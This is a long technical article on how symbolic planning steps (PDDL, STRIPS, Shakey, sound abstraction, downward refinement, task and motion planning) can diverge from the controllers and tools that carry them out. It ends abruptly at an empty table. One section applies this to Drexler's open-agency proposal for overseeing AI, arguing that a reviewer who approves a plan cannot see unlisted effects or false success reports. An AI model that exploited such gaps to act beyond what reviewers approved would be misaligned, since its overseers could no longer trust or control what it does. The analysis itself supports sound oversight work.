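# The gap between symbolic plan steps and the controllers or tools that execute them

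## What a plan step states and what it leaves out

Symbolic planning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the planner, works out a sequence of actions leading from a known starting situation to a goal. The planner works only with descriptions of the facts that hold at the start, the facts that should hold at the end, and the conditions and effects of each available action. Its output is a list of named steps. *AI Planning* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2012) gives a typical six-line plan for stacking toy blocks, which begins by picking up block b and stacking it on block a. For an arm to carry out these steps, another program, which is not part of the plan, has to send commands to its motors. Similarly, an office agent whose plan includes paying a supplier needs banking software to make the payment. What the other program does can differ from what the plan describes, and a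 person who has read only the plan cannot see where.

### One action in full

Many planners read their actions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a committee wrote for a 1998 planning competition so that different planners could attempt the same problems. With the predicates of *4 Op-blocks world*, a small domain file about blocks on a table, the action of picking up a block looks like this:

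```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters   (?b - block)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?b) (ontable ?b))
  :effect       (and (holding ?b)
                     (not (handempty))
                     (not (clear ?b))
                     (not (ontable ?b))))
```

The parameter ?b is a placeholder for a block's name. Filling it with A gives the plan step pick-up(A). The precondition is that the hand is empty, nothing sits on A, and A is on the table. The effect lists one fact that becomes true, that the hand holds A, and three that stop being true.

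Bacchus (2000), in *Subset of PDDL for the AIPS2000 Planning Competition*, gives the exact rule for simple actions of this kind. Treat a state S as the set of facts that hold in it. The step is applicable in S if and only if its precondition is true in S. The next state is then

S′ = (S − Del) ∪ Add,

where Add holds the plain facts in the effect and Del the negated ones. Suppose A and a second block, B, both stand uncovered on the table and the hand is empty. That makes five facts: ontable(A), clear(A), ontable(B), clear(B) and handempty. After pick-up(A) the rule leaves three, which are holding(A), ontable(B) and clear(B). The two facts about B came through untouched because the effect does not mention B.

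That last feature is a convention for avoiding what logicians call the frame problem. An earlier planning system by the computer scientist Cordell Green needed a separate axiom for every relation that an action did *not* affect, for instance that objects stay put when the robot drives somewhere. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, describe a planner for a mobile robot that names only the affected relations and carries everything else over. The saving is large when a world model holds 170 axioms, as that robot's soon did. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, call this the "STRIPS assumption" and acknowledge its limitations. Their planner assumed that only one action happens at a time, that actions are effectively instantaneous, and that nothing changes except through the plan.

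PDDL inherited the convention, so if the vocabulary has a predicate and an action's effects leave it out, the description implies that it doesn't change. Pick-up(A) implies that B is still on the table afterward, which is false if the arm sweeps B to the floor. If the vocabulary has no predicate for a fact, the description implies nothing about it. The blocks file can't express where on the table B stands, so nudging B five centimeters doesn't contradict the plan, even if B now hangs over the edge.

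### What the description omits

The PDDL manual (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) describes the language as a way to express the "physics" of a domain. Here "physics" means which predicates exist, which actions are possible and what their effects are, not masses or forces. An engineer implementing pick-up(A) would still need to choose the grasp (from above or from the side, and on which faces), the arm's path, the grip force and the speed of the motion. The engineer would also have to decide what the arm does if A slips, and find out what else moves during the action.

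Some of this is missing because the language cannot express it. In the 1998 version, an effect cannot contain an "or", so it cannot state that either the hand is holding A or A is on the floor. Later dialects allow several outcomes with probabilities. Others add time. For example, *PDDL Domain and Problem File Example*, from the documentation for the robot software framework ROS, gives a pick-up action a fixed duration of 10. The planner can schedule around that number, but the file does not ensure that the arm finishes on time.

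Other omissions are the author's choice. The manual's worked example is a briefcase that someone carries between home and office. The action for moving the briefcase states that whatever is inside moves too, including a paycheck that was supposed to stay at home. An author could likewise write that picking up a tray moves the cups on it. PDDL 1.2 also lets an author expand an action into simpler ones. However, an action may have an expansion or an effect, but not both, and every expansion ends in primitive actions, which are again names with preconditions and effects.

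A payment step in the same notation might read:

```
(:action send-payment
  :parameters   (?s - supplier ?m - amount)
  :precondition (and (owed ?s ?m) (funds-cover ?m))
  :effect       (and (paid ?s ?m) (not (owed ?s ?m))))
```

With the blanks filled in, the step is send-payment(supplier, 200 dollars). It does not specify which account the money leaves, what fees apply, or whether the supplier receives 200 dollars or 200 less a charge. It also does not specify whether the software should try again if the bank's server fails to respond, and a second try might pay the supplier twice. The step also omits the data sent with the money, such as bank details, an invoice or the name of the employee who approved the payment.

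It also contains a mistake that is easy to miss. The effect omits funds-cover, so by the convention above, the account can still cover 200 dollars after paying 200 dollars. A planner could schedule 200-dollar payments to ten suppliers from a balance of 200 dollars, and the plan would be formally valid.

### Models of what, models of how

A *controller* is a program that continuously turns sensor readings into motor commands, for example to hold a gripper's force steady. A *skill* is a reusable robot behavior, programmed or learned, that a plan step can call by name and that usually runs one or more controllers. A *tool*, the software counterpart of a skill, is a function or web service that an AI agent calls by name with arguments, typically after reading a short text description of it. A *refinement* of a plan step is the concrete motion, program or sequence of calls that carries it out.

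*The actor's view of automated planning and acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2014) draws a corresponding distinction between *descriptive* and *operational* models. A descriptive model gives an action's conditions, effects and costs (the "what") and is used for planning. An operational model gives the way to perform the action in its context (the "how") and is used for acting. The PDDL texts above are descriptive models. An operational model of pick-up(A) would be a program with loops, sensor readings and branches for when something goes wrong.

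One descriptive model usually corresponds to many refinements. In an example from Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, buying a ticket is a single step in a traveler's plan, but the procedure depends on whether the trip is by bus, train or airplane and whether the ticket comes from a travel agency or a web service. Their warehouse robot can perform the same goto with different methods for finding its position, following a path and avoiding obstacles. It may have to switch methods halfway, and it may drive differently when holding an object.

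A robot's move action works only if the path is free of obstacles and has enough landmarks for the robot to keep track of its position, but a typical goto(x, y) step states neither condition.

Nau (2022), in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning and Acting*, says a planner can sometimes ignore how an action gets done if engineers have arranged the environment to make actions predictable. Automated warehouses are the usual example. The 2014 paper is more critical of the common assumption among planning researchers that robot makers will supply tidy goto, put and take commands. According to that paper, the makers did not do this and instead avoided the hard problems by building orderly environments.

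### Shakey and STRIPS

The separation of planning from motion goes back to Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on from 1966 to 1972 (Nilsson 1984, *Shakey the Robot*). Shakey was a wheeled cart with a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors. It had no arm and moved large boxes by pushing them. Its planner was STRIPS. In a footnote to their paper *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) distinguish an "operator" from its "action routine". The planner applies operators to a world model while it searches for a plan, and the robot moves only when an action routine runs.

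*Research and Applications*, SRI's report by Raphael, Duda and colleagues on the year to October 1971, describes the system in five levels. The lowest was the vehicle with its radio links. Above it were low-level actions such as ROLL and TILT, then intermediate-level routines such as PUSH, then STRIPS. The top level was PLANEX, an *executive*, meaning software that starts and monitors routines to carry out a plan. Later robot builders settled on a similar division, which they call a three-layer architecture.

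The operator for PUSH leaves out much of what its routine does. The operator requires that the robot, the box and the target location be in the same room and that the box be pushable. Its effects put the box at the target and the robot next to the box. The routine plans a path around obstacles, drives the robot behind the box, makes contact, and then overrides the robot's stopping reflexes. One of these is a protective reflex that keeps the robot still while a touch sensor is pressed, so the robot could not push without the override. Somebody reading the plan would not learn that the reflex was going to be switched off.

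### Four kinds of gap

A plan step and its execution can come apart in four ways, and the Shakey documents contain an example of each.

**No refinement exists.** The PUSH routine fails if it finds no path wide enough for the box and the robot, or if the robot cannot get behind the box. The operator has no such condition. In a cluttered room STRIPS can therefore produce a plan that is valid by its own rules and that no motion can carry out. (Planning researchers call the property that rules this out *downward refinement*.)

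A refinement can exist but fail when run, as when a good path is available but the box drops off the pushbar on the way. Raphael and colleagues observe that actions in the real world frequently miss their intended result. By default, their routines tried the same line of instructions up to three times before returning control to the calling program. Retrying makes sense for this kind of failure, but it only wastes time in the cluttered room.

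**The step works but has unlisted effects.** When the lowest-level pushing routine ends, the robot backs up two feet to free its touch sensors. The step has succeeded because the box is where the plan specified, but the operator doesn't mention the robot's retreat.

A report of success can be wrong. Shakey's software marked a movement as "settled" once it had stopped, whether the robot had reached its destination or run into an unexpected obstacle. The intermediate routines returned in the same way whether they had finished, run out of applicable instructions or hit the retry limit, so the calling program had to test for the result itself. Fikes and Nilsson concede that their execution monitor made no allowance for a faulty sensor, so even that test could mislead.

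The same four gaps apply to the block and the payment:

| Gap | pick-up(A) | send-payment(supplier, 200 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| No refinement exists | A stands wedged in a corner and the gripper fits around no pair of its faces | The agent's only payment tool cannot reach banks in the supplier's country |
| Refinement fails when run | The fingers close on A and it slips out | The bank rejects the transfer |
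| Unlisted effects | The arm lifts A and knocks B over | The supplier gets the money, and a fee leaves the account as well |
| Wrong report of success | The gripper closes on air and the skill returns "done" | The tool returns "sent" for a transfer that never leaves the bank |

More than one of these can happen in a single run. An arm may drop A and knock B over, and its skill may still return "done".

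### Approving a plan that something else carries out

The gap matters most where one party judges a plan and another executes it. Eric Drexler, writing at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes such an arrangement, the "open agency" model, as a safer way to use capable AI. Some AI systems generate many candidate plans, separate systems and people compare them and choose one, and other systems carry it out in bounded steps with budgets and monitoring. Much of the appeal is that a reviewer can read the plan, which would be hidden inside a single opaque agent. Drexler notes that plan descriptions must be interpretable as actions by the components that execute them, and that humans may be able to interpret them too, "with caveats". The four gaps are a large part of those caveats, because the executing component interprets the description by refining it, and the reviewer has seen only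 the description. Approval therefore covers only what the plan describes. A manager who approves send-payment(supplier, 200 dollars) has agreed that the supplier will receive that sum, but not to which account pays or what the software does if the bank fails to answer. Drexler's monitoring could catch some of the resulting problems, but only if someone has decided what to check beyond the effects the plan lists.

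## When an abstract step can be counted on to have a working execution

STRIPS could produce valid plans that Shakey had no way to carry out. Whether a planner can make this mistake depends on how its symbolic model relates to a more detailed one. Researchers have proposed several conditions on this relation, ranging from the strictest, which guarantees that every valid symbolic plan has a working execution in the detailed model, to the loosest, which allows valid plans that have none.

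### From detailed states to symbolic facts

A detailed state x of a robot's workspace specifies the position of every object, the angle of every joint in the arm, and so on. The *abstraction function*, written α here, maps each detailed state to a symbolic state S, the set of facts such as ontable(A) that hold in it. Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022), in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, build this function from classifiers, one for each predicate. A classifier takes a detailed state and some named objects and returns true or false. The one for holding(A) might check that the fingers press on A and that A is off the table. The abstraction function collects the facts whose classifiers return true:

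α(x) = { ψ : c_ψ(x) = true },

where ψ ranges over every fact the predicates can express about the objects present, and c_ψ is the classifier for ψ.

Moving A by a millimeter changes the detailed state x but usually not the symbolic state α(x), so one symbolic state corresponds to many detailed ones. In *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, Srivastava, Russell and Pinto write γ(S) for the set of detailed states that α maps to S. The robot is in only one of these states at a time, and the plan doesn't specify which.

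Now let f(x, a) be the detailed state that motion a produces from x, and let F(S, step) be the next symbolic state by PDDL's add-and-delete rule. The motion carries out the step from x if

α(f(x, a)) = F(α(x), step).

An abstract step has a working execution from a detailed state if some motion from that state results in the same facts as applying the step's symbolic rule. The conditions that researchers have proposed differ mostly in which detailed states must have such a motion.

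### One block and two grasps

Suppose a robot can pick up block A with a top grasp or a side grasp, and has to put A on a shelf that has another board close above it. A hand that holds A from above hits this board, so only the side grasp works. The symbolic step put-on-shelf(A) has the precondition holding(A). It makes on-shelf(A), clear(A) and handempty true and holding(A) false.

| Motion | Detailed state before | Detailed state after | Symbolic facts after |
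|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up with top grasp | A on the table | Hand holds A from above | holding(A) |
| Pick up with side grasp | A on the table | Hand holds A by its sides | holding(A) |
| Place on shelf | Hand holds A by its sides | A on the shelf | on-shelf(A), clear(A), handempty |
| Place on shelf | Hand holds A from above | None, since the hand hits the board | None |

The plan pick-up(A), put-on-shelf(A) is valid by the symbolic rules, and each step has a motion that works from some state. The sequence still fails if the robot picks up A with a top grasp and cannot change its grip during put-on-shelf(A). The symbolic rules don't rule this out because holding(A) is true whichever grasp the robot used.

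### Sound abstraction

The strictest condition comes from work in the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about how actions change the world. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, start from two theories of the same agent, one high-level and one low-level. A *refinement mapping* connects them. It assigns each high-level action a program of low-level actions, which may leave choices open, such as which grasp to use. It also assigns each high-level fact a low-level formula that spells out when the fact holds. (Evaluating all these formulas in a detailed state amounts to applying the abstraction function.)

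The definition of soundness pairs symbolic situations with detailed ones, beginning with the two initial situations. Every pair has to meet three requirements:

1. The two situations agree on every high-level fact.
2. If a high-level action is executable in the symbolic situation, its program can run to completion in the detailed one, and the resulting situations form a pair again.
3. If the program can run to completion in the detailed situation, the action is executable in the symbolic one, and the resulting situations form a pair again.

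Logicians call such a pairing a *bisimulation*. A theory can leave some facts open, so it may fit several possible worlds, which are called its models. The high-level theory is a *sound abstraction* of the low-level theory if every model of the low-level theory is bisimilar to some model of the high-level theory.

Banihashemi and colleagues show that if the high-level theory implies that a plan is executable and achieves a goal, the low-level theory implies that some refinement of the plan is executable and achieves the low-level translation of that goal. In their example, an agent has to bring a shipment from a warehouse to a café. The high-level plan is to take route A, take route C, and deliver. At the low level, each route consists of two roads, one road on the map is closed, and delivering means unloading and then getting a signature. A dispatcher who checks the three high-level steps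 can be sure that a working sequence of six low-level actions exists.

When the low-level theory leaves facts open, the refinement that works may differ from one possible world to another. For example, if one side of A is against a wall and the theory doesn't specify which, a side grasp exists in every case, but the robot has to find out which approach is free before it can use it.

#### Why the steps don't need backtracking

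Normally, when a program refines a plan, an early choice can rule out a later step. If the chosen grasp makes it impossible to place the object on the shelf, for example, the program must go back and try another grasp. With ten candidate motions for each of six steps, it may have to try up to a million combinations.

Soundness ensures that the program never has to undo a finished step. Every refinement of the first step that runs to completion leads to a detailed situation paired with the same symbolic situation. If the second step is executable in that symbolic situation, requirement 2 gives it a working program from each of those detailed situations. The same reasoning applies to every later step. The program can therefore keep any completed refinement of a step and move on to the next. With ten candidate motions for each of six steps, it tries at most sixty. It may still have to search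 within a step, for instance for a road that isn't closed.

The same argument shows that all completed refinements of a high-level action have the same effects on the high-level facts. If only those facts matter, someone who approves the action doesn't need to know which refinement the robot will use.

#### What goes wrong with the two grasps

The two-grasp description is not sound, and no precondition in the existing vocabulary can fix this. The detailed situations that result from the two grasps would both have to pair with the one symbolic situation after pick-up(A). If put-on-shelf(A) is executable in that symbolic situation, requirement 2 fails for the top grasp. If an engineer adds a precondition that makes it non-executable there, requirement 3 fails for the side grasp.

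An engineer could add a new fact, held-by-sides(A), and make it a precondition of put-on-shelf(A). But the two refinements of pick-up(A) would then differ in a high-level fact, which soundness also forbids. Banihashemi and colleagues suggest either splitting the action or using more abstract facts. More abstract facts would hide the grasp again, so the engineer should split the action into pick-up-top(A) and pick-up-side(A). The engineer can also keep the vocabulary and change the programs, either by removing the top grasp from pick-up(A) or by writing put-on-shelf(A) so that the robot sets A down and picks it up by the sides when it has to.

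#### Checking for soundness

Banihashemi and colleagues also give a necessary and sufficient test. The low-level theory must entail the translated starting facts. After any sequence of refined actions, an action's translated precondition must be true exactly when its program can run. Finally, each program must change the high-level facts as the high-level theory describes. The send-payment step fails this last condition because its effect leaves out funds-cover.

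Testing whether an abstract step can be counted on to have a working execution generally requires theorem proving. For finite systems, researchers have built an automatic checker that handles medium-sized examples in reasonable time. In *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead compute the high-level theory from the low-level one, for a restricted class of mappings. They use a blocks world as their low-level example.

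Soundness relates a high-level theory to a low-level theory, so it adds no evidence about the robot itself. If the low-level theory leaves out the possibility that A slips from the fingers, the high-level theory can be sound and A can still slip. An engineer can sometimes prove that a controller keeps within certain bounds, which makes the low-level theory more trustworthy.

### Complete abstraction

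Completeness is the converse condition, which requires every model of the high-level theory to have a bisimilar model of the low-level theory. If the abstraction is complete and the low-level theory proves that some refinement of a plan achieves a goal, the high-level theory also proves that the plan achieves it. A reviewer working at the high level therefore doesn't miss any workable plan that the high-level actions can express.

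The abstraction in the delivery example is sound but not complete. Priority shipments are not allowed to take route B, and the high-level theory doesn't specify whether this shipment has priority. The low-level theory implies that it does, because the shipment is express and express shipments count as priority. A plan that uses route B is therefore *consistent* with the high-level theory, even though the low-level theory proves that the plan has no refinement. Soundness guarantees a refinement only for plans that the high-level theory proves will work, so a reviewer who approves a plan because nothing rules it out has no such guarantee.

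Completeness is much less useful without soundness. Suppose the low-level theory leaves open whether A is too heavy to lift, while the high-level theory includes the assumption that A is light. The abstraction is complete because every high-level model corresponds to a low-level model in which A is light. But a plan that lifts A can be approved at the high level and still fail, because A may be heavy.

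### Downward refinement

Planning researchers usually require a weaker property than soundness. Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, consider planners like ABSTRIPS, which first ignores some preconditions and then inserts steps to satisfy them. A hierarchy of descriptions has the downward refinement property if, whenever a problem has a concrete solution, the planner can refine every abstract solution into a concrete one without looking for a different abstract solution.

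The main appeal of the downward refinement property is speed. Suppose a search has three options at every step and the solution is 27 steps long. A direct search would consider up to 3²⁷ sequences, or about 7.6 trillion. Bacchus and Yang's *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* models how much search is needed when the planner works in stages. With three rounds of refinement, each of which triples the length of the plan, the planner carries out 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 small searches over 27 sequences each, or 351 sequences in total. This assumes that the small searches don't interfere with one another and that the planner never has to abandon an abstract solution.

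In experiments that Bacchus and Yang describe, abstraction improved efficiency only where most abstract solutions had refinements, and elsewhere it sometimes slowed the planner down. The downward refinement property requires every abstract solution to have a refinement at the next level down. Bacchus and Yang call this a strong requirement that hierarchies don't often meet, so they introduce a probability p that an abstract solution has such a refinement, with p = 1 when the property holds. According to *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011), researchers can rarely guarantee the property in actual planning domains.

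Bacchus and Yang (1992), in *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving*, find that abstraction speeds up search a lot when p, the probability that an abstract plan can be refined at the next level, is very high or very low, but not necessarily in between. A likely explanation is that the planner spends little time on bad abstract plans that fail immediately, whereas at intermediate values many of them survive several rounds of refinement before failing. Someone who approves plans cares about p for a different reason: with a single level of refinement, it is the proportion of approved plans that the robot can carry out. A value that allows fast planning may therefore be far too low for approval.

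#### The proviso, and a version for single steps

The downward refinement property applies only where a concrete solution exists. If a suction cup that lifts blocks from above replaces the robot's hand, no motion will put A on the shelf. The two-step symbolic plan is still valid, and this doesn't violate the property. So even a hierarchy with the property can produce plans that the robot can't execute, if the task is impossible.

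Silver and colleagues define the property for single steps. It holds if, from every detailed state in which a step is applicable, some motion carries out the step. A planner can then again refine a plan from left to right, but it has to check that each motion produces the listed effects. Under soundness, it can skip this check because any program that finishes produces them. The two-grasp example fails this version of the property only in the state where the hand holds A from above.

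It fails Bacchus and Yang's version as well, given the right starting point. Let the robot begin with A already in a top grasp. The one-step plan put-on-shelf(A) is then valid and has no refinement, although the task has a solution: set A down, pick it up by the sides, and place it on the shelf. If A starts on the table, on the other hand, the two-step plan does have a refinement, and the planner finds it by choosing the side grasp. (A planner in the ABSTRIPS style may also insert the set-down and the second pick-up as extra steps, in which case the one-step plan becomes refinable too. What counts as a refinement makes a real difference here.)

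Srivastava and colleagues prove a sufficient test for a related condition. If an accurate, deterministic description drops some predicates, and none of them appears in any action's precondition, then every detailed state can follow every transition in the abstract description. The blocks description fails this test because it drops the grasp, which matters to the shelf placement. Robot descriptions often drop predicates that matter in this way. In another example from the same paper, a robot empties a dishwasher using a model that records each dish's position on a three-dimensional grid. Even if the robot's sensors and motors are perfect, the best policy in that model may still have it reach for a plate when a spatula blocks every possible path of the arm.

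It is easier to guarantee the opposite direction, from concrete to abstract. In ABSTRIPS-style hierarchies, every problem with a concrete solution also has an abstract one, because dropping preconditions can't make a plan invalid. *The Fast Downward Planning System* lists this as the *upward solution property*. If a planner correctly reports that no abstract plan exists, a reviewer can therefore conclude that no concrete plan exists, even where a valid abstract plan doesn't guarantee a concrete one.

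### Angelic semantics

A planner without the downward refinement property can still try to prove that a particular plan has a working refinement. *Angelic semantics*, which Srivastava and colleagues credit to Marthi, Russell and Wolfe, is a way to do this before working out the motions. "Angelic" means that the planning agent itself will settle the choices left open in a step, so it can settle them to suit its goal. With *demonic* choices, the environment decides, and the agent has to be ready for every outcome.

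The reachable set of a step contains every detailed state that some refinement of the step can lead to. For pick-up(A), these are the states where the hand holds A from above or by its sides. The reachable set of a whole plan comes from applying each step to every state the previous steps can reach. If put-on-shelf(A) follows pick-up(A), the plan's reachable set contains states with A on the shelf, all reached with the side grasp. A plan has a working refinement if and only if its reachable set contains a goal state.

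Computing reachable sets exactly is usually too expensive, so the planner works with bounds:

L ⊆ Reach ⊆ U.

The lower bound L contains only states that some refinement certainly reaches. The upper bound U includes every reachable state and perhaps others. If L contains a goal state, the plan has a working refinement, and the planner can commit to it and fill in the details later. If U contains no goal state, the planner can discard the plan. If U contains a goal state but L does not, the planner has to examine more detailed versions of the plan.

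Vega-Brown and Roy (2018), in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, bound the cost of an abstract step that leads from one set of states to another. Their lower bound is at most the cost of the cheapest path between the sets. Their upper bound is at least the cost of the cheapest path into the target set from the worst starting state. A finite upper bound therefore proves that every starting state has a path into the target set, and an infinite lower bound proves that none does.

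For put-on-shelf(A), starting from the set of all states where holding(A) is true, the tightest lower bound is finite because of the side grasp, and the upper bound is infinite because of the top grasp. These bounds don't prove whether the step has a working execution. If the planner divides the starting set by grasp, both bounds can be finite for the side grasp and both are infinite for the top grasp, which settles the question. The angelic approach needs this distinction just as soundness did, but the planner can introduce it when a plan requires it.

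A planner also has to be careful when it combines bounds on single steps. Vega-Brown and Roy give a navigation example in which one abstract step moves within region 1 to region 2 and another moves within region 3 to region 4. Each step has many paths, but no point lies in regions 1, 2 and 3 at once, so no path can do one and then the other. To carry a finite upper bound across two steps, the planner has to know that the second step can start from every state where the first can end.

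A plan that passes the angelic test has at least one working execution. The test does not prove that the robot will use it.

### Who picks the grasp

If the planner chooses the grasp and takes the shelf into account, it picks the side grasp and the plan can always succeed. Suppose instead that the controller behind pick-up(A) chooses, perhaps by taking whichever grasp looks most stable in the camera image, and that it uses the top grasp 70% of the time. The plan then succeeds 30% of the time, even though its two symbolic lines are the same in both cases. A longer plan that shelves three such blocks, with independent choices, succeeds 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If the robot can set A down after a top grasp and try again, its chance of getting a side grasp within three tries is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

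A model can be wrong about which choices the planner controls. If it treats the grasp as the planner's choice when the controller decides it, the plan looks safer than it is. Srivastava and colleagues illustrate the reverse mistake with a gripper that can place a block from the left or the right. If the model treats the direction as beyond the robot's control, no plan can guarantee that the gripper ends up on the left, although the robot could choose to put it there.

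Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2023), in *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories*, split each action into the agent's choice and the environment's reaction. A *weak plan* achieves the goal if the environment reacts favorably, while a *strong plan* achieves it however the environment reacts. In their example, a car has to reach a destination and may get a flat tire on any road. The short route is only a weak plan because it passes through a place with no spare tire. A longer route through places that stock spares is a strong plan.

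Their main result is that if an agent has a strong plan at the abstract level, and can always execute the abstract actions to completion at the concrete level, then the plan has a refinement that is also strong. A strong plan works even when the environment makes unfavorable choices. If the controller chooses between the two grasps itself, a modeler would treat it as part of the environment, which makes pick-up(A), put-on-shelf(A) a weak plan. To get a strong one, the planner needs a fact that records which grasp was used and a branch that, after a top grasp, sets A down and picks it up again with another action that is sure to grasp it by the sides.

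### A step that works from at least one state

Silver and colleagues require much less than downward refinement, which would be unrealistic for their system because it learns its predicates and operators from demonstrations, and learned abstractions typically lose important geometric information. For each step with its objects filled in, they require only that the controller can carry out the step from at least one detailed state, using some parameter setting that the system might propose there. Downward refinement requires a working motion from every detailed state in which the step is applicable.

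The two-grasp description passes this weaker test because pick-up(A) works from the table and put-on-shelf(A) works from a side grasp. It would pass even if the system proposed only top grasps. Each step would still work from some state, but the robot could never get from the table to the side grasp that put-on-shelf(A) needs, so the plan would fail every time.

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a valid symbolic plan may therefore have no working execution, although the condition does rule out steps that could never do what they describe. Their planner proposes a symbolic plan, searches for motions to match it, and tries another plan if the search fails. A reviewer has better grounds for approving a plan once the planner has found matching motions and checked them in its detailed model, because the plan then has at least one execution that works in that model.

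### Effects the vocabulary has no word for

Even a sound abstraction doesn't make a symbolic plan a faithful account of what will happen, because requirement 1 compares the two levels only on the high-level facts.

Suppose an engineer has made the blocks description sound by removing the top grasp from pick-up(A). Suppose also that a cup of water stands next to A, and that the low-level theory has a new fact, spilled(cup), which becomes true whenever the hand moves in for a side grasp. The high-level vocabulary has no word for the cup. Assume the spill affects no other fact and doesn't stop any program from running. All the translated facts then keep their truth values, and the same programs can run in the same situations. The old pairing of symbolic and detailed situations still meets all three requirements, so the high-level theory is still sound, even though the robot spills the water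 every time. A reviewer therefore can't infer from soundness whether the cup stays upright.

The vocabulary has no word for the grasp or the spill, but only the grasp broke soundness, because it affected something the vocabulary does cover: whether put-on-shelf(A) could run. The spill would also break soundness if the water made A too slippery to hold. A hidden change becomes apparent only if it eventually affects a high-level fact or prevents a step from running. Many changes people care about, such as a scratch on A, do neither.

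Completeness doesn't help, because it only ensures that the high-level theory captures everything the low-level theory entails about high-level actions and conditions, and whether the cup spilled isn't one of those conditions. Fang and colleagues rely on an operation called *forgetting*, which weakens a theory by removing a set of symbols but keeps exactly the same consequences among sentences that don't use them. If you forget spilled(cup), you keep every conclusion about A and the shelf that doesn't mention the spill, but lose the one about the water.

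Payments work the same way. Suppose send-payment can go through either of two services, and one of them passes the supplier's bank details to another company. If the vocabulary covers only debts, payments and balances, the description can be sound with either service. Its guarantee covers only whether the supplier gets the money, so the manager who approves the step can't tell from the description where the bank details will go.

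Adding the missing words to the vocabulary helps, because a sound description must then represent facts such as spilled(cup) correctly. But somebody has to think of the cup beforehand, and every added word can force the engineer to split more actions, as held-by-sides(A) did. Banihashemi and colleagues note that one low-level theory can have many abstractions, each useful for a different purpose. A vocabulary that makes plans quick to find may be poor for reviewing them.

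Reports of what an agent did have the same limit. Banihashemi and colleagues give conditions under which every low-level run made up of refined high-level actions translates back into exactly one sequence of those actions, so that software can explain the agent's behavior to a client or manager. For the robot next to the cup, the translation is pick-up(A), put-on-shelf(A), whether or not there is water on the table.

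## Checking geometry and motion before the robot moves

Silver and colleagues' planner searches for a symbolic plan and matching motions together, an approach roboticists call *task and motion planning*, or TAMP. A TAMP system normally gives the robot a plan only after it has found an arm path for every step and checked each path against three-dimensional models of the surroundings. It therefore deals with the first of the four gaps, a step that has no refinement, before anything moves. It can also rule out some unlisted effects. For instance, if block B is in the model, the system rejects any path on which the arm would knock B over.

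### From a named step to a path

Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, use the term *plan skeleton* for a list of steps whose numerical values are still blank. A skeleton for moving block A onto a tray looks like this:

```
move(q0, path1, q1)
pick(A, q1, p0, g)
move-holding(A, g, q1, path2, q2)
place(A, q2, p1, g)
```

Here q0, q1 and q2 are *configurations* of the arm, meaning lists of all its joint angles. The poses p0 and p1 give A's position and orientation before and after the move, and the grasp g gives the position of the hand relative to A. At the start, the planner knows only q0 and p0. A typical system finds the rest in five stages:

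1. A symbolic planner searches for a skeleton, using preconditions and effects as usual.
2. Samplers propose values for the grasp g and the placement p1. They draw placements directly from the poses in which A rests on the tray, because a pose drawn at random from all of space has zero probability of being one of these.
3. The planner computes joint angles that put the hand where each proposal needs it, a calculation known as *inverse kinematics*. A hand pose has six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, so an arm with seven joints usually has one degree of freedom to spare. Some poses are out of reach, and then the calculation has no solution.
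4. A collision checker sets the model of the arm to those joint angles and tests whether it overlaps with any object.
5. A motion planner looks for a path between the two configurations that is free of collisions all the way along.

For the first move, the last stage needs a continuous path τ such that

τ(0) = q0, τ(1) = q1, and F(τ(λ)) = 1 for every λ between 0 and 1,

where F(q) is 1 if the arm in configuration q collides with nothing and 0 if it does. Many motion planners try random configurations and connect the ones that pass. They test the connections at closely spaced points, so a thin obstacle can escape notice if the spacing is too wide.

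When a stage fails, the planner can draw another value, such as a different grasp. The grasp g appears in both the pick and the place, so the planner has to find one that suits both. The symbolic description with two grasps in the previous section couldn't ensure this. Sometimes no values work. In an example from Garrett and colleagues, a robot has to put a pot on a burner where a kettle already stands. Every placement of the pot fails, so the planner needs a new skeleton in which the robot first moves the kettle.

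### Ways of joining the two levels

TAMP systems differ mainly in the order in which they do this work. Shakey's software found the symbolic plan first and then planned the motions, but it could not switch to a different symbolic plan if the motions were impossible. Modern *sequencing-first* systems can. They save time by checking geometry only for steps that appear in a plausible plan, but on long tasks they may try many plans that fail.

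*Satisfaction-first* systems sample grasps, placements and configurations in advance, record which combinations are possible, and then run a symbolic planner on this finite set. They work well when sampling takes little computation. However, *Kinodynamic Task and Motion Planning using VLM-guided and Interleaved Sampling* (2025) points out that the number of samples can grow very quickly and that many of them are unnecessary.

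*Interleaved* systems check each step while they are still building the plan, so they can abandon a plan at its first impossible step.

Optimization is another way to fill in the blanks, and it can follow a symbolic search or run alongside one. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Optimization-based Task and Motion Planning*, write the whole problem as a search for the symbolic actions and motions that minimize

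Σₖ Σₜ L_path(xₖ,ₜ, uₖ,ₜ) + L_goal(x_final).

The index k counts the symbolic steps and t the moments within a step. The robot's state x includes its joint positions and speeds, and u stands for the motor commands. L_path is a penalty on the motion, for example for effort, and L_goal scores the final state. The solution must also satisfy the symbolic rules, the robot's dynamics and its joint limits, and avoid collisions. This form suits tasks such as stacking three objects so that A ends up as high as possible with little effort, where nobody can list the goal states beforehand. However, the full problem is often intractable. The usual numerical methods repeatedly improve a first guess and can get stuck on a result that still violates a constraint.

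Erdem, Patoglu and Schüller (2013), in *Levels of Integration between Low-Level Reasoning and Task Planning*, measured how much the timing of the checks affects planning. In one set of problems, two robots carried long objects together around obstacles. In the other, a four-legged robot had to place its feet without losing balance. The table gives the average time to the first workable plan, with a limit of two hours per problem.

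| When the geometric checks run | Two robots carrying objects (10 problems) | Four-legged walking (20 problems) |
|---|---|---|
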